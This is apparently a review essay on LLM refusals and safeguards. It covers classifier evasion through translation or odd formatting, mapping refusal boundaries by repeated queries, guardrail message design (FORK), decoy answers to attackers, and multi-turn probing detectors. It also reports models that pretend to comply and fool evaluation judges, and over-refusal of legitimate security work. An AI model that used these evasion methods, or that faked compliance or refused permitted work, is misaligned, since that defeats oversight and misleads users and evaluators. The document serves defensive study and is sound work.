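Irregular formatting could affect refusals in a different way, by changing the tokens a model processes. Tokens are short fragments of text that the system converts into numbers. A common word such as "museum" may be a single token, but putting a space between each letter turns it into roughly one token per letter, and a misspelling may split it into fragments that rarely occur together. A translation is a different sequence of tokens, and often a longer one if the language was uncommon in the training data. Structure matters too, because a question inside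 a table or a block of code is surrounded by text that more often accompanies data than requests.

A person can see that all these versions contain the same question, but a model has to learn that they do. Models learn to interpret untidy text and many languages from vast amounts of general writing, whereas their refusal training uses far fewer examples. If most of those examples are in tidy English, the model may understand a garbled request well enough to answer it without reliably connecting it to the refusals it has learned.

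A similar mismatch can occur between the model and a classifier that screens its messages. To keep classifiers fast and cheap to run, providers often use smaller models with narrower training. Suppose the museum adds a classifier to block questions about what its paintings are worth, and trains it on French and English. If a visitor asks about a painting's value in Basque, the classifier may miss the subject and let the message through to the assistant, which understands Basque and answers. A crude classifier might also flag a harmless question about how to shoot a portrait in poor light because it contains the word "shoot", even though the assistant would have understood the question.

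The provider can narrow the gap by tidying or translating messages before the classifier checks them, or by training the classifier on more varied text. It can also check the reply, which will often be in ordinary prose even if the request wasn't. Irregular formatting is a risk when the classifier can't interpret a message but the model still can, since a message too garbled for the model won't get a useful answer.

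### A measurement of misleading formatting

McCauley and colleagues tested whether formatting affects how often models resist an instruction placed in the text that a tool returns. They compared a plain version with one formatted to look as if the instruction came from outside that text. On average, models resisted the plain version in 75.4% of cases and the disguised version in 69.6%. Adding a short acknowledgement of the tool's genuine content did not change the average. A further version that also asked the model to switch tasks lowered the average resistance rate to 64.0%.

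Individual models varied widely around these averages. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every version every time, and GPT-5.4 fell only from 97.6% to 95.0% when the formatting changed. Kimi K2.5 fell from 75.4% to 63.5%. Grok 4.20 with reasoning resisted the disguised version more often than the plain one (60.6% versus 50.6%), perhaps because the odd formatting made the instruction look suspicious. Detailed warnings about tool text reduced the average effect of the formatting from 6.8 points to 4.6.

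This formatting works by imitating the boundary between sources, so the experiment is another test of the instruction hierarchy. McCauley and colleagues' figures don't measure the effect on refusals of the odd spacing and symbols on Lakera's list, and that effect could be larger or smaller than six points.

### Refusals of reworded requests

A prober may also simply reword a request. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, looked for cases where a model accepts one wording of a harmless request and refuses a similar one. They took 2,000 prompts from three existing collections and generated five variants of each by replacing words, changing the formality, making sensitive terms milder or stronger, or rewriting the sentence.

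Each variant had to pass three automatic checks. It had to score at least 0.60 for similarity in meaning to the original, have no more than 90% character overlap with it, and receive a safety score in the middle range of 0.30 to 0.70. This produced about 10,000 prompts that the researchers consider harmless, though many resemble something risky. A similarity threshold of 0.60 is fairly loose, so some variants may not have kept the original meaning.

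The researchers gave each prompt once to each of nine models, with a fixed safety instruction, and identified refusals by typical phrases. They matched each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted, then calculated a confusion score for each pair. The score combined the differences between the two prompts in their tokens' internal representations (40%), the probabilities the model predicted for their tokens (10%), and how predictable the whole prompt was for the model (50%). They called a refusal severely confused if its average score was at least 0.75.

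| Model | Share of prompts refused | Share of refusals above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 47.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| o3 | 8.1% | 29.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 20.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |

Anonto and colleagues conclude that models with similar refusal rates can differ greatly in how consistently they refuse. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused 4.7% of the prompts, but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals were above the threshold and almost none of Qwen's were.

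The second column deserves some caution because the models' average scores all lay between 0.670 and 0.754, so the threshold of 0.75 turns small differences into large ones. The meaning of a high score is also debatable. It shows that the model processed the refused prompt and its accepted neighbours differently, but that may be because they weren't very similar. A low score is arguably worse, because the model then processed two prompts in nearly the same way and still refused only one. A simpler measure would be the share of original prompts whose variants drew both answers and refusals, but the main results don't include it.

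Anonto and colleagues also report that Mistral 7B's refusals were more consistent when the wording looked risky, but the groups compared were very small. About 19 of 32 refusals were above the threshold among close variants that reused much of the original wording and looked safe, compared with about 5 of 18 among close variants that shared little wording and looked risky. In a third group, with little shared wording and a low risk score, about 3 of 11 were above the threshold. Shared wording may therefore explain the difference better than risk does.

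The first column is easier to interpret. The two Llama 2 models, released in 2023, refused about 60% of these supposedly harmless prompts, while the others refused between 2% and 8%. Because every prompt was meant to be harmless, the study can't show how often rewording gets a model to give forbidden help.

### Chance or a repeatable weakness

Anonto and colleagues set the temperature to zero to make the replies predictable, but they ran each prompt only once. Larsen found some mixed results even at the lowest temperature, so part of the apparent inconsistency between neighbouring prompts could be due to chance. Measuring how much would require running each prompt several times.

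This matters when a provider is deciding what to repair. Suppose its testers try 100 wordings of a request that the model should refuse, once each. The model wrongly answers each of 98 wordings 5% of the time, and each of the other two, which expose a real weakness, 80% of the time. The testers should expect about six or seven answers, of which only one or two will come from the weak wordings. If they treat every answer as evidence of a real weakness, they will be wrong about most of them.

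Testers can distinguish weak wordings from ordinary ones by repeating each wording that succeeded. In ten more attempts, a weak wording should produce about eight answers, while an ordinary one has about a 1% chance of producing three or more. The testers can then add the weak wordings to the model's training or its classifier. The ordinary ones need a different remedy, such as a second safeguard that checks the reply, because their wording didn't cause the failure.

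McCauley and colleagues' five runs provide part of this check. No model's overall score had a standard deviation of more than 2.5 points across runs, so luck can't explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3. But a model could fail a different set of conflicts in each run and still get nearly the same score, because random changes in individual results mostly cancel out over more than 2,000 conflicts.

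## What a refusal teaches an attacker, and what it should say

Anyone who receives a refusal learns that the request failed, and may also learn why and which safeguard acted. By sending the message again, they may learn how consistently the system refuses it. A provider can't hide the decision unless it pretends to answer, but it can choose how much to say about the reason. The best evidence comes from agents rather than chat, and it suggests that a refusal can be useful to honest users without helping attackers much. Careful wording alone isn't enough to achieve this, because hand-written explanations made attacks easier.

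### What a reply can reveal

The decision alone carries little information. Information theory measures information in bits, and the answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one. It carries less if the answer was predictable. When a prober knows that a system refuses a message with probability *p*, seeing the result provides, on average,

information = −*p* log₂(*p*) − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

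Seeing whether the system refuses gives an attacker, on average, one bit of information for a message that it refuses half the time, and about 0.08 bits for one that it refuses 99% of the time. An attacker who asks for something well inside the blocked region therefore learns almost nothing. UK AISI says that the classifiers protecting large commercial models typically reveal only whether each attempt was blocked. That defeats most earlier automated attacks, which relied on richer feedback such as a confidence score.

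A refusal that names one of eight equally likely policy areas gives the attacker three more bits of information and suggests which part of the message to change. A free-text refusal can even reveal what it is meant to protect. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports 895 trials in which someone tried to extract a protected value that the model had already read. The value appeared in 52 of the final answers, and 27 of those were refusals that quoted it. Three of the nine set-ups never leaked it. A developer could prevent such leaks by checking each reply for the value or by keeping the value away from the model.

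An attacker can sometimes tell from the timing of a refusal which layer acted. A reply that breaks off halfway suggests that the request got through and a safeguard then stopped the output.

A prober needs more than one message to learn whether a model refuses consistently, but this can be the most useful thing they learn. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers asked the company's o3 model for the same figures on setting off fireworks from a distance in two different ways. One question read like an engineering exercise, and the other sounded slightly more suspicious. The model answered the first in full and refused the second. A prober who compared the two replies would conclude that the refusal depended more on the apparent purpose of the question than on the content of the answer.

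Campbell and colleagues found a cruder pattern in the requests from their cyber-defence competition. Models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", but only 11.2% of prompts without such words that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning. An attacker who notices this can avoid the words, while an honest defender who doesn't notice keeps getting refusals.

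### Why a boundary is costly to map

If refusals depended on a single quantity, such as the dose mentioned in a question about a medicine, a prober could find the boundary quickly. Each answer would halve the range where the boundary could be, so 20 answers would narrow that range to about a millionth of its original size.

Requests in ordinary language differ in many ways at once, including topic, purpose, tone and level of detail. If a message can have or lack each of 20 features, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations. If refusals followed no pattern, the prober would have to try every combination. If they depended on only one feature, five well-chosen messages would identify it, because each could include about half of the remaining candidates. Real boundaries lie between these extremes. A safeguard that reacts mainly to a few alarming words is closer to the second, so it is easy to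 map, and it also annoys honest users.

Random variation in the replies further increases the number of attempts a prober needs. Telling a refusal rate of 90% from one of 80% takes about 200 attempts with each wording, because a single reply gives only about 0.014 bits of information about which rate is correct, even if the two rates seemed equally likely beforehand. The prober has to repeat this testing for every new wording.

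An attacker needs only one reliable gap, however, not a complete map. UK AISI got past Anthropic's classifiers with about 660,000 queries and OpenAI's with about 800,000, on accounts exempt from bans. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint, *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, that they approximated the decisions of commercial guardrails for less than $85.

These costs aren't comparable because the goals were different. UK AISI wanted detailed answers to forbidden questions, so it had to find rare exceptions to a boundary that nearly always held. Yao and colleagues wanted a copy of the guardrail that usually makes the same decisions. Such a copy can match the guardrail's decisions on almost every message and still be wrong about the few exceptions an attacker needs.

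The units also differ. UK AISI puts the cost of its queries at about $330 and $210, so money wasn't much of an obstacle for either team. Neither figure includes the researchers' time, and UK AISI's attack took months to develop. The number of queries is a better guide to how hard an attack would be on an ordinary account, where each flagged message makes a ban more likely.

### Three ways to reject a payment

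When a guardrail blocks an agent's action, its message has two possible readers: the agent, which needs to know how to finish the job, and an attacker who may be watching. Man and colleagues built their guardrail, FORK, around this problem. In their rent example, the landlord's notice raises the tenant's monthly payment from €1,100 to €1,200, but the attacker's planted instruction leads the agent to propose sending the money to the wrong account. The guardrail rejects the payment and can then say one of three things:

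| Message | What the agent does | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| The request can't be completed as it stands | Gives up, so the rent stays at €1,100 | Only the knowledge that the payment failed |
| A new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records | Looks for a second record | A condition to fake, by forging the second record |
| The user's request covers changing the amount of the existing payment, not its recipient | Pays €1,200 to the landlord's usual account | No condition that a false claim could meet |

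The third message is safer because it describes the user's instructions without revealing the guardrail's test. An attacker can forge a transaction record but can't change what the tenant originally asked for, provided the system stores that request securely.

In five trials of this scenario, an agent that received the fixed message never completed the rent increase. With FORK's messages, it succeeded in four. In one of those trials, the attacker had planted false payment details, and the agent tried to change the tenant's Spotify subscription instead of the rent. FORK's message pointed out the mistake and identified the right payment, and the agent corrected it. The attacker then planted a new false claim about that payment, which the agent ignored.

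### Deciding before explaining

FORK makes one call to a language model for each action the agent proposes. The model decides whether to allow the action before it writes the message. It has separate written instructions for decisions and messages, so advice about being helpful can't loosen the decision. The separation also makes failures easier to diagnose. The decision instructions need work if the guardrail approved a bad payment, and the message instructions need work if the attacker used something in a refusal.

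A refusal message must always describe a problem that the reader can check, without revealing how the guardrail detected it. It must also never offer a way forward that relies only on the user's word. If a user can proceed by confirming a payment, for instance, an attacker can simply confirm it.

The other instructions come from experience. One concerns confidential lists, such as the destinations to which a company allows transfers. The guardrail may say that the requested destination isn't on the list, but it must not name those that are, or confirm or deny other candidates. A single denial reveals little, but someone who collects enough of them can work out the list, just as an attacker can map a refusal boundary one answer at a time.

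To produce these instructions, Man and colleagues wrote 65 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a harmless goal and a harmful one in the same simulated environment, with the same tools. Both might involve changing a scheduled payment, so a guardrail has to distinguish changes the user authorised from those the user didn't. Blocking every such change would stop the attack but fail the harmless task.

An attacking model then makes five attempts at each harmful goal. It reads every message from the guardrail, as a real attacker might, and uses what it learns in the next attempt. A program checks what changed, such as whether the money moved, because the agent's account could be wrong. Another model reviews the results and revises the written instructions. The attacker also improves its own instructions. The researchers repeated this for four rounds on each side without changing the weights of any model.

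### What the messages cost and gained

The main test, FORK-World, has 677 scenarios adapted from published collections. In 474 of them, an honest user gives the agent a task and an attacker interferes. A task, harmful or harmless, counts as completed if any of five attempts succeeds. Without a guardrail, attacks succeeded in 78.4% of these 474 scenarios on average across three agents. With FORK running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, they succeeded in 14.1%, and the agents still completed more than 85% of the harmless tasks when no attacker was present.

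Those figures don't show what the messages contributed. For that, Man and colleagues compared several versions of the guardrail with a single agent, Qwen3-Next-80B:

| Guardrail model | Decisions | Message | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 95.0% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Basic | Fixed | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Basic | Explanation under hand-written rules | 39.3% | 60.1% |
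| Qwen3-32B | Learned | Learned | 31.1% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Basic | Fixed | 22.8% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Learned | Fixed | 22.6% | 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Learned | Learned | 22.1% | 86.1% |

With the smaller guardrail model, hand-written rules for explanations were a poor tradeoff. They raised attack success by 9 points over a fixed message, even though they told the guardrail not to reveal its methods, and helped the agent finish only 1.5 points more of its harmless tasks. The learned version brought attack success back down to 31.1%, close to the level for a fixed message, and the agent completed 9.8 points more harmless tasks than it did with the fixed message.

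That version had also learned to make better decisions, so the improvement can't be attributed to its messages alone. The comparison with Sonnet 4.5 separates the effect of the messages from that of the decisions. With learned decisions in both cases, replacing the fixed message with a learned one raised the completion of harmless tasks by 26 points, and attack success didn't rise. This is the strongest evidence in the study that a guardrail's messages can explain its refusals without helping the attacker.

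A 9-point difference is about 43 of the 474 scenarios, which is probably too many to be luck, while a 0.8-point difference is about four. But each learned version comes from a single training run, and another run might have produced better or worse instructions. The detailed comparisons also cover only one agent.

Explanations seem to be risky because the attacker can read them. In AgentDojo, a different test whose attacks are fixed in advance and don't adapt to the guardrail's messages, the hand-written explanations raised attack success only from 1.2% to 2.7%. It also mattered whether the attacker could read the messages during training. When the researchers hid them from the attacking model, the finished guardrail let through 39.5% of attacks on FORK-World, about as many as the version with hand-written explanations. A company that tests its refusals only on honest users would be in a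 similar position, because nobody would have tried to exploit the refusals.

However, FORK-World gives the attacker unusual power. The attacker can rewrite both the user's message to the agent and the text that tools return, and can see every reply. An attacker who has only planted a sentence in a web page usually can't see how a guardrail responds to it, so a clear explanation may weaken the defense by much less than 9 points.

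### Why chat refusals are different

FORK's messages are about an agent's actions, and its method doesn't transfer directly to refusals in chat. The third rent message works because the tenant and the attacker are different people, and the guardrail can refer to what the tenant authorised. In a chat, the person who asked for the forbidden thing is usually the one who reads the refusal, so there is no separate, legitimate request to refer to.

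Man and colleagues did include 203 scenarios in which the requester is the attacker. In these, FORK on Sonnet 4.5 reduced the attack success rate from 55–77%, depending on the agent, to 24–35%. That is a large reduction, but many more attacks still succeeded than when there was an honest user's request to check against. These scenarios contained no harmless tasks, so they can't show whether an explanation would help someone the guardrail refused by mistake.

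Two of FORK's permanent rules still seem sensible for chat. A refusal shouldn't offer a condition that anyone can meet by making a claim, such as "I can only discuss this with medical professionals", and it doesn't need to describe how the system recognised the problem. It can still name the general concern and suggest a next step for an honest user. Nobody has yet tested chat refusals of this kind as thoroughly as Man and colleagues tested theirs, with an attacker who reads and exploits every message.

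### Partial answers instead of refusals

OpenAI used to train its models either to comply or to refuse, depending largely on what the user seemed to intend. That works badly for questions with both innocent and harmful uses, because a general answer may be harmless even though a detailed one would be dangerous. For GPT-5, the company instead used safe completions, a method that judges the content of the answer.

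The model learns to choose among three kinds of response. It answers harmless questions in full. For restricted subjects it gives general information without practical details, so it might describe common methods of car theft but not explain how to carry them out. If it can't safely give even partial help, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative. A user who states an intention to hurt someone should get a refusal even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

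During the last stage of training, Yuan and colleagues score each response for helpfulness (*h*) and safety (*s*), both between 0 and 1, and multiply the scores:

reward = *h* × *s*

As an invented example, suppose a full answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Its reward is the product of the two scores, which is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer with useful alternatives might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it. Multiplying also has a weakness, because a fully helpful answer that is only half safe would earn 0.5, more than the bare refusal. The method therefore relies on the model finding a safe answer that is also useful.

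To test the method, the researchers trained two otherwise similar models, one with refusals and one with safe completions. Reviewers compared the models' answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illegal behaviour and similar subjects. Some of the prompts were innocent. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, and 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. In a larger test with automatic grading, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on openly malicious prompts about wrongdoing, although the researchers think the extra failures were mostly minor.

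The method also seems to make failures less serious. Among the answers that broke the rules in a test of 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the researchers judged 42.7% of o3's and 14.7% of GPT-5's to be moderately or highly harmful. The two models differ in many other ways, so safe completions may not account for the whole improvement.

Safe completions probably make it less rewarding to reword a request so that it looks more innocent, because the model judges its own answer. When asked the fireworks question that o3 had answered, GPT-5 declined to give the figures and referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data. But a prober can also learn more from a partial answer than from a flat refusal, by seeing how much detail the model gave and whether the next wording produced a little more. Yuan and colleagues tested prompts from ordinary use, not attackers who revise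 their requests after each reply, so it isn't known which effect is larger.

A provider can also improve the reply without changing what it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to do this by shaping the response towards an explanation and constructive alternatives. The method is similar to FORK's separation of the decision from the message, but it applies to a model's own refusals.

### Answers that mislead on purpose

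Some researchers would rather give suspected attackers a false answer than a refusal. Under the working definition in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), withholding information is deceptive only if there is evidence of an attempt to create or preserve a materially false impression. A worthless answer presented as a real one is deceptive by this standard, but a fixed refusal is not, because the user knows that something is being withheld. Anthropic's original limit on Fable 5's help with AI development was also deceptive by this standard if users reasonably believed that they were getting the model's best work.

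The argument for deception is that refusals help automated attacks improve. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proposes replying with a fake success so that the attacking program stops searching. In its system, ProAct, when the model refuses a request, a second model writes a reply that looks harmful and relevant but contains nothing useful, sometimes in a code such as Morse. The second model works from a summary of the request, which makes it less likely to produce something dangerous by accident. A third model judges whether the fake is convincing and sends it back for revision if it isn't.

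Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct with six models, four automated attacks and four collections of harmful requests. The reduction in attack success they advertise, up to 94%, is their best single result. The average reduction ranged from 61 percentage points for a small Qwen model to 11 for GPT-5-mini, which was already harder to attack. In one case, the strongest attack's success rate against a Llama model fell only from 79% to 69%.

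The experiment may also overstate how well the defence works, because the same small model, GPT-4.1-mini, normally judged success for the attacker and helped to refine the fake answers. An attacker who knew about ProAct could use a different judge or keep going after an apparent success. A person could also try the answer and find that it didn't work. The defence therefore depends on attackers not expecting it, which is the kind of secret Kerckhoffs warned against relying on.

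*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to keep the attacker busy instead. The name comes from honeypots like the ones GreyNoise runs. One part of the system delays a suspected attacker with ambiguous replies, and another gives advice that seems useful but doesn't help. A third looks for patterns in the conversation, and a fourth coordinates the rest. Li and colleagues report that the system reduced attack success by an average of 68.77% compared with other defences and did not affect harmless queries. The models they tested, such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old.

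### When the deceived user is innocent

Li and colleagues' test set contained only 100 harmless conversations. Even if HoneyTrap had misjudged none of them, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would mislead users in 30,000 of them. Harmful and harmless requests can also be very similar. In one of the paper's examples, an attack leads up to a request for an article asserting that a president is an addict, while the example of a harmless query is a request for an article about a politician's substance abuse.

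Zhao and colleagues accept that fake answers would confuse honest users, so they send them only after a refusal. But honest users whom the model refuses by mistake could still get fake answers. Campbell and colleagues report that models refused 12.2% of requests in the cyber-defence competition, where every request was legitimate. Under ProAct, the students who were refused could have received fake security advice instead. Zhao and colleagues' evidence that the system does no harm is a test of whether models follow ordinary instructions, such as keeping to a format. A model has little reason to refuse such instructions, so the test provides almost no evidence about people who get a fake answer by mistake.

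A false answer can do more harm than a refusal because the user may act on it. A student who is refused help with blocking an intruder can look elsewhere, but one who receives a plausible method that doesn't work may believe that the computer is protected. If users learn that a provider gives false answers in place of refusals, they will also have reason to doubt its genuine answers on sensitive subjects.

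Some models give fake answers without any added system. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) gave more than 80 models harmful requests and a choice between refusing, complying and pretending to comply. Many preferred to pretend, although GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did. Because the prompt described pretending as an option and gave examples, the results don't show how often models pretend in normal use. In one fake answer, QwQ-32B gave instructions for making two poisons that don't exist.

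The researchers also asked models to produce fake answers on purpose, and found that more capable models produced more convincing ones. The fakes fooled every automatic judge they tried, including some designed to check whether the answer was accurate as well as whether the model had complied. Attackers who use such judges would waste their time. A provider that uses them to test its own safeguards would too, because it would count fake answers as real failures.

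A provider can avoid this problem by examining the model's activations, from which the researchers could reliably detect deliberate falsehoods. Independent testers usually can't examine the activations. An outside researcher might therefore mistake a decoy for a dangerous answer and report it, and a company that uses decoys could dismiss a report of a real failure by saying the answer was a decoy.

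## Can probing be recognised within a single account?

A provider can recognise some probing from one account's messages, but it will also wrongly flag many innocent users. A series of messages is better evidence than a single one because it shows how the sender reacts to refusals. Several research groups have built detectors that use this evidence. Most of these detectors do well on attacks like those in their training data, but their results on ordinary conversations are much less consistent. If probers are rare, most of the users flagged by even an accurate detector will be innocent.

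### One message is weak evidence

A message is evidence of probing only if probers send messages like it more often than other users do. If 20% of probers' messages contain code-like formatting, compared with 10% of everyone else's, a message with that formatting doubles the odds that its sender is a prober. If one sender in a thousand is a prober, the chance rises to about one in 500, so the sender is still almost certainly not a prober.

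Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, tested how well a detector can judge individual messages. Annotators labelled 2,302 messages from 158 conversations in which medical students practised on a language model that played the patient. They counted a message as a jailbreak if it pulled the exercise towards unprofessional, irrelevant or unsafe behaviour, a much broader definition than usual.

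Small language models then scored each message for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction, and a classifier used the four scores to decide whether the message was a jailbreak. The best classifier correctly classified about 90% of the 281 messages in the final test. It caught 82% of the jailbreaks but also flagged 17 of the 220 harmless messages, so a quarter of its flags were wrong.

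The harmless messages that most of the classifiers flagged included an unfinished sentence, a theatrical description of walking into the room, and slang such as "You and me both, brother!" The annotators also labelled a question about whether the patient often felt disoriented as a jailbreak, although a doctor might ask it.

Errors in judging single messages also affect detectors that look at whole conversations, because these often start by scoring each message. *THRD* (2026), which describes a defence against attacks spread over several messages, warns that an over-sensitive score at this stage leads to unnecessary refusals later. Under one version of its scoring instructions, sensitive words alone don't indicate risk, and the scoring model must consider both a harmless and a harmful reading and prefer the lower score unless the structure of the request supports the harmful one.

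### What a sequence of messages adds

Several messages from one account can show a pattern that no single message contains. Each of the most useful patterns also has innocent causes:

| Pattern | What a prober might be doing | What an innocent user might be doing |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording after a refusal | Finding out which words caused it | Correcting a misunderstanding by an over-cautious model, fixing spelling mistakes, or writing in a second language |
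| One request in many framings | Finding a purpose or role that gets an answer | Trying out scenes for a novel, or debugging a prompt for an application |
| An abrupt change of role or tone | Testing whether a new identity or mood changes the answer | Becoming distressed, starting a game, or pasting in somebody else's text |
| Repeated flags | Testing the refusal boundary again and again | Working in security, medicine or biology |

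Rewording after a refusal is probably the most informative of these signs, because it is a reaction to the safeguard itself. The Chinese-linked actor did this when Gemini refused to help with a compromised system. But legitimate users also reword their requests when a model refuses them by mistake. Students in the American cyber-defence competition had a reason to try again each time a model refused a legitimate request.

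The way a request changes can help to distinguish probers from innocent users. An innocent user who rewords a request usually makes it clearer and keeps the same purpose. A prober is more likely to keep the request and change the reason for it, for example by claiming to be a nurse in one message and a novelist in the next. Incompatible claims are stronger evidence of probing than repetition is, but they aren't proof, because application developers often test a prompt with several invented users.

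Several flags with the same cause are hardly better evidence than one. For example, if a classifier wrongly treats the word "exploit" as a sign of an attack, it will flag a security engineer repeatedly.

An abrupt change of subject is even weaker evidence. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) tested a suspicion score based partly on how far a conversation had moved from its starting point. They used 750 gradual attacks and 132 ordinary chats, all with three user messages. Ordinary users changed the subject more than the attackers did, and when an attack was compared with an ordinary chat, the attack received the higher score only about 8% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

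### From similar images to similar requests

The idea of judging an account by its series of queries comes from image recognition. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) wanted to catch people while they were making adversarial examples. An attacker who sees only the model's label for each image has to send thousands of nearly identical images. Any one of them looks harmless, but few ordinary users would send so many.

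Chen and colleagues' detector stores each account's recent images. A small neural network turns each image into a list of 256 numbers, and is trained to give altered copies of the same picture similar lists. For each new image, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier images and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector flags the account. They chose a threshold that would flag 0.1% of their training images if someone sent them in random order.

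Two existing attacks always succeeded against the protected model, but they triggered 6,377 and 288 flags on average. Both triggered a flag about once every 51 images, nearly the maximum rate for a detector that needs 50 earlier images. If the provider closed the account at each flag, the attacker would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to fool the model once.

Attackers who know about such a detector can evade it more often. Chen and colleagues tried to disguise the attacks and found that the detector still worked, but *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports that four defences of this type, including theirs, were highly vulnerable to attackers who adapted to them. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on how many attacks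 these defences can detect, given the trade-off with false positives. Whether such defences can withstand adaptive attacks on image models remains open. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a newer detector that an adaptive attack could beat only by adding a lot of visible noise.

The method is harder to apply to language because similar wording and similar meaning often come apart. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, measures repetition by dividing the number of three-word sequences that two messages share by the number of different sequences in both. A score above 0.5 counts as a repeat. Suppose a bank customer asks, "Can you tell me how to open this account without visiting a branch?" If the customer changes "open" to "close", the two messages share 8 of 14 sequences and score 0.57, although the requests are opposites.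 If the customer instead asks, "What are the steps for opening this account if I can't get to a branch?", the score is 0, although the request is the same. (Corll's program skips messages this short, but longer ones can have the same problem.)

A language model can compare meanings instead of words, so it would probably recognise the second pair. It might still treat the first pair as close, because both messages are about the same account. This difference matters in a discussion of safeguards, because a question about preventing a poisoning resembles a question about causing one.

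Ordinary behaviour also differs. Chen and colleagues could assume that an innocent user's images would be mostly unrelated, but people in a conversation normally stay on one subject. Someone who asks ten questions about a new medicine, or sends the same program ten times with small corrections, produces a series of very similar messages. A text detector therefore has to distinguish repeated attempts at one request from continued interest in one subject.

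### Adding up suspicion

Providers have good reason to look beyond single messages. EPFL's *How attackers persuade AI agents to break the rules* reports that some AI agents completed harmful tasks about twice as often when the request was spread over a conversation. Most detectors for conversations target attacks like these. None of the studies below tests whether its detector can recognise someone who only wants to learn what a model refuses, so their evidence about probing is indirect.

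Corll's detector is the easiest to follow. It runs in a filter between an application and the model and searches each message for phrases in several categories, such as role changes and claims of authority. Each category has a weight, and a message's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, capped at 1.

The filter then has to combine the scores. An average won't work, because four messages that each score 0.5 also average 0.5, and so does a single such message. If the threshold is 0.7, a persistent attacker can continue for as long as they like. Corll instead uses:

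score = highest message score + 0.45 × share of messages with a match + bonuses

Four messages at 0.5 now score 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, which is over the threshold. The bonuses are for matches in several categories, scores that rise over at least three messages, and repetition. The repetition bonus is 0.7, so four long, similar messages in a row are enough to block a conversation even if none contains a suspicious phrase. A programmer who keeps resubmitting slightly corrected code could trigger a block.

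On 10,654 conversations, the detector caught 90.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless conversations. This false-positive rate is unusually useful because nearly all the harmless conversations were real ChatGPT conversations from a public collection called WildChat. However, the rate may be higher in general use, because Corll selected conversations in which every message was labelled non-toxic, which may have excluded some angry or distressed users. The false positives included role-play, stories with authority figures, and honest questions about a model's abilities.

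The detection rate is less convincing, because Corll built most of the attacks from sentences that fitted the detector's own categories. Raising the weight on persistence from 0.375 to 0.4 increased the detection rate by 12 points, because a whole group of these artificial attacks reached the threshold at once. The detector also missed every attack in two other collections, where the attackers used innocuous wording.

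### When more context helps

A detector that sees more of a conversation should make better decisions, but the evidence is mixed. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), false positives fell from 51% to 22% of harmless conversations, and missed attacks fell from 6.3% to 4.2%, when the detector judged each message together with the user's earlier ones. A 22% false positive rate would still be unacceptable in a public service.

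Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, found the opposite with a different method. Their detector calculates how a model's parameters would have to change to make the model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure", then compares this change with the typical change for openly harmful requests. They applied it to groups of consecutive messages and scored each conversation by its highest-scoring group. On real conversations, the detector worked best when each group contained only one message and got worse as the groups grew. They think the harmless messages diluted the signal from the harmful ones.

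General-purpose safety models seem to have the same difficulty. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on either a whole conversation or only its last five messages. Three did better with the shorter version, and the fourth did equally well with both.

Albrethsen and colleagues at the security company Highflame use a detector that keeps a running summary of the conversation. It turns each new message into numbers and uses them to update the summary, so it doesn't have to reread earlier messages. In the company's own test, it caught 83% of 210 attacks, after an average of 4.24 turns, and 14% of its flags were wrong. This implies that it flagged roughly 28 of 800 harmless conversations, or about 3.5%. Some of those it flagged were complex requests for a model to use software functions, which the detector apparently misclassified as malicious code.

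*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) describes a detector that scores every prompt from an account, even across separate conversations, and stores up to 30 of the most suspicious. A language model then looks for a pattern among them. This deals with dilution, because a suspicious message stays stored even if hundreds of harmless ones follow it.

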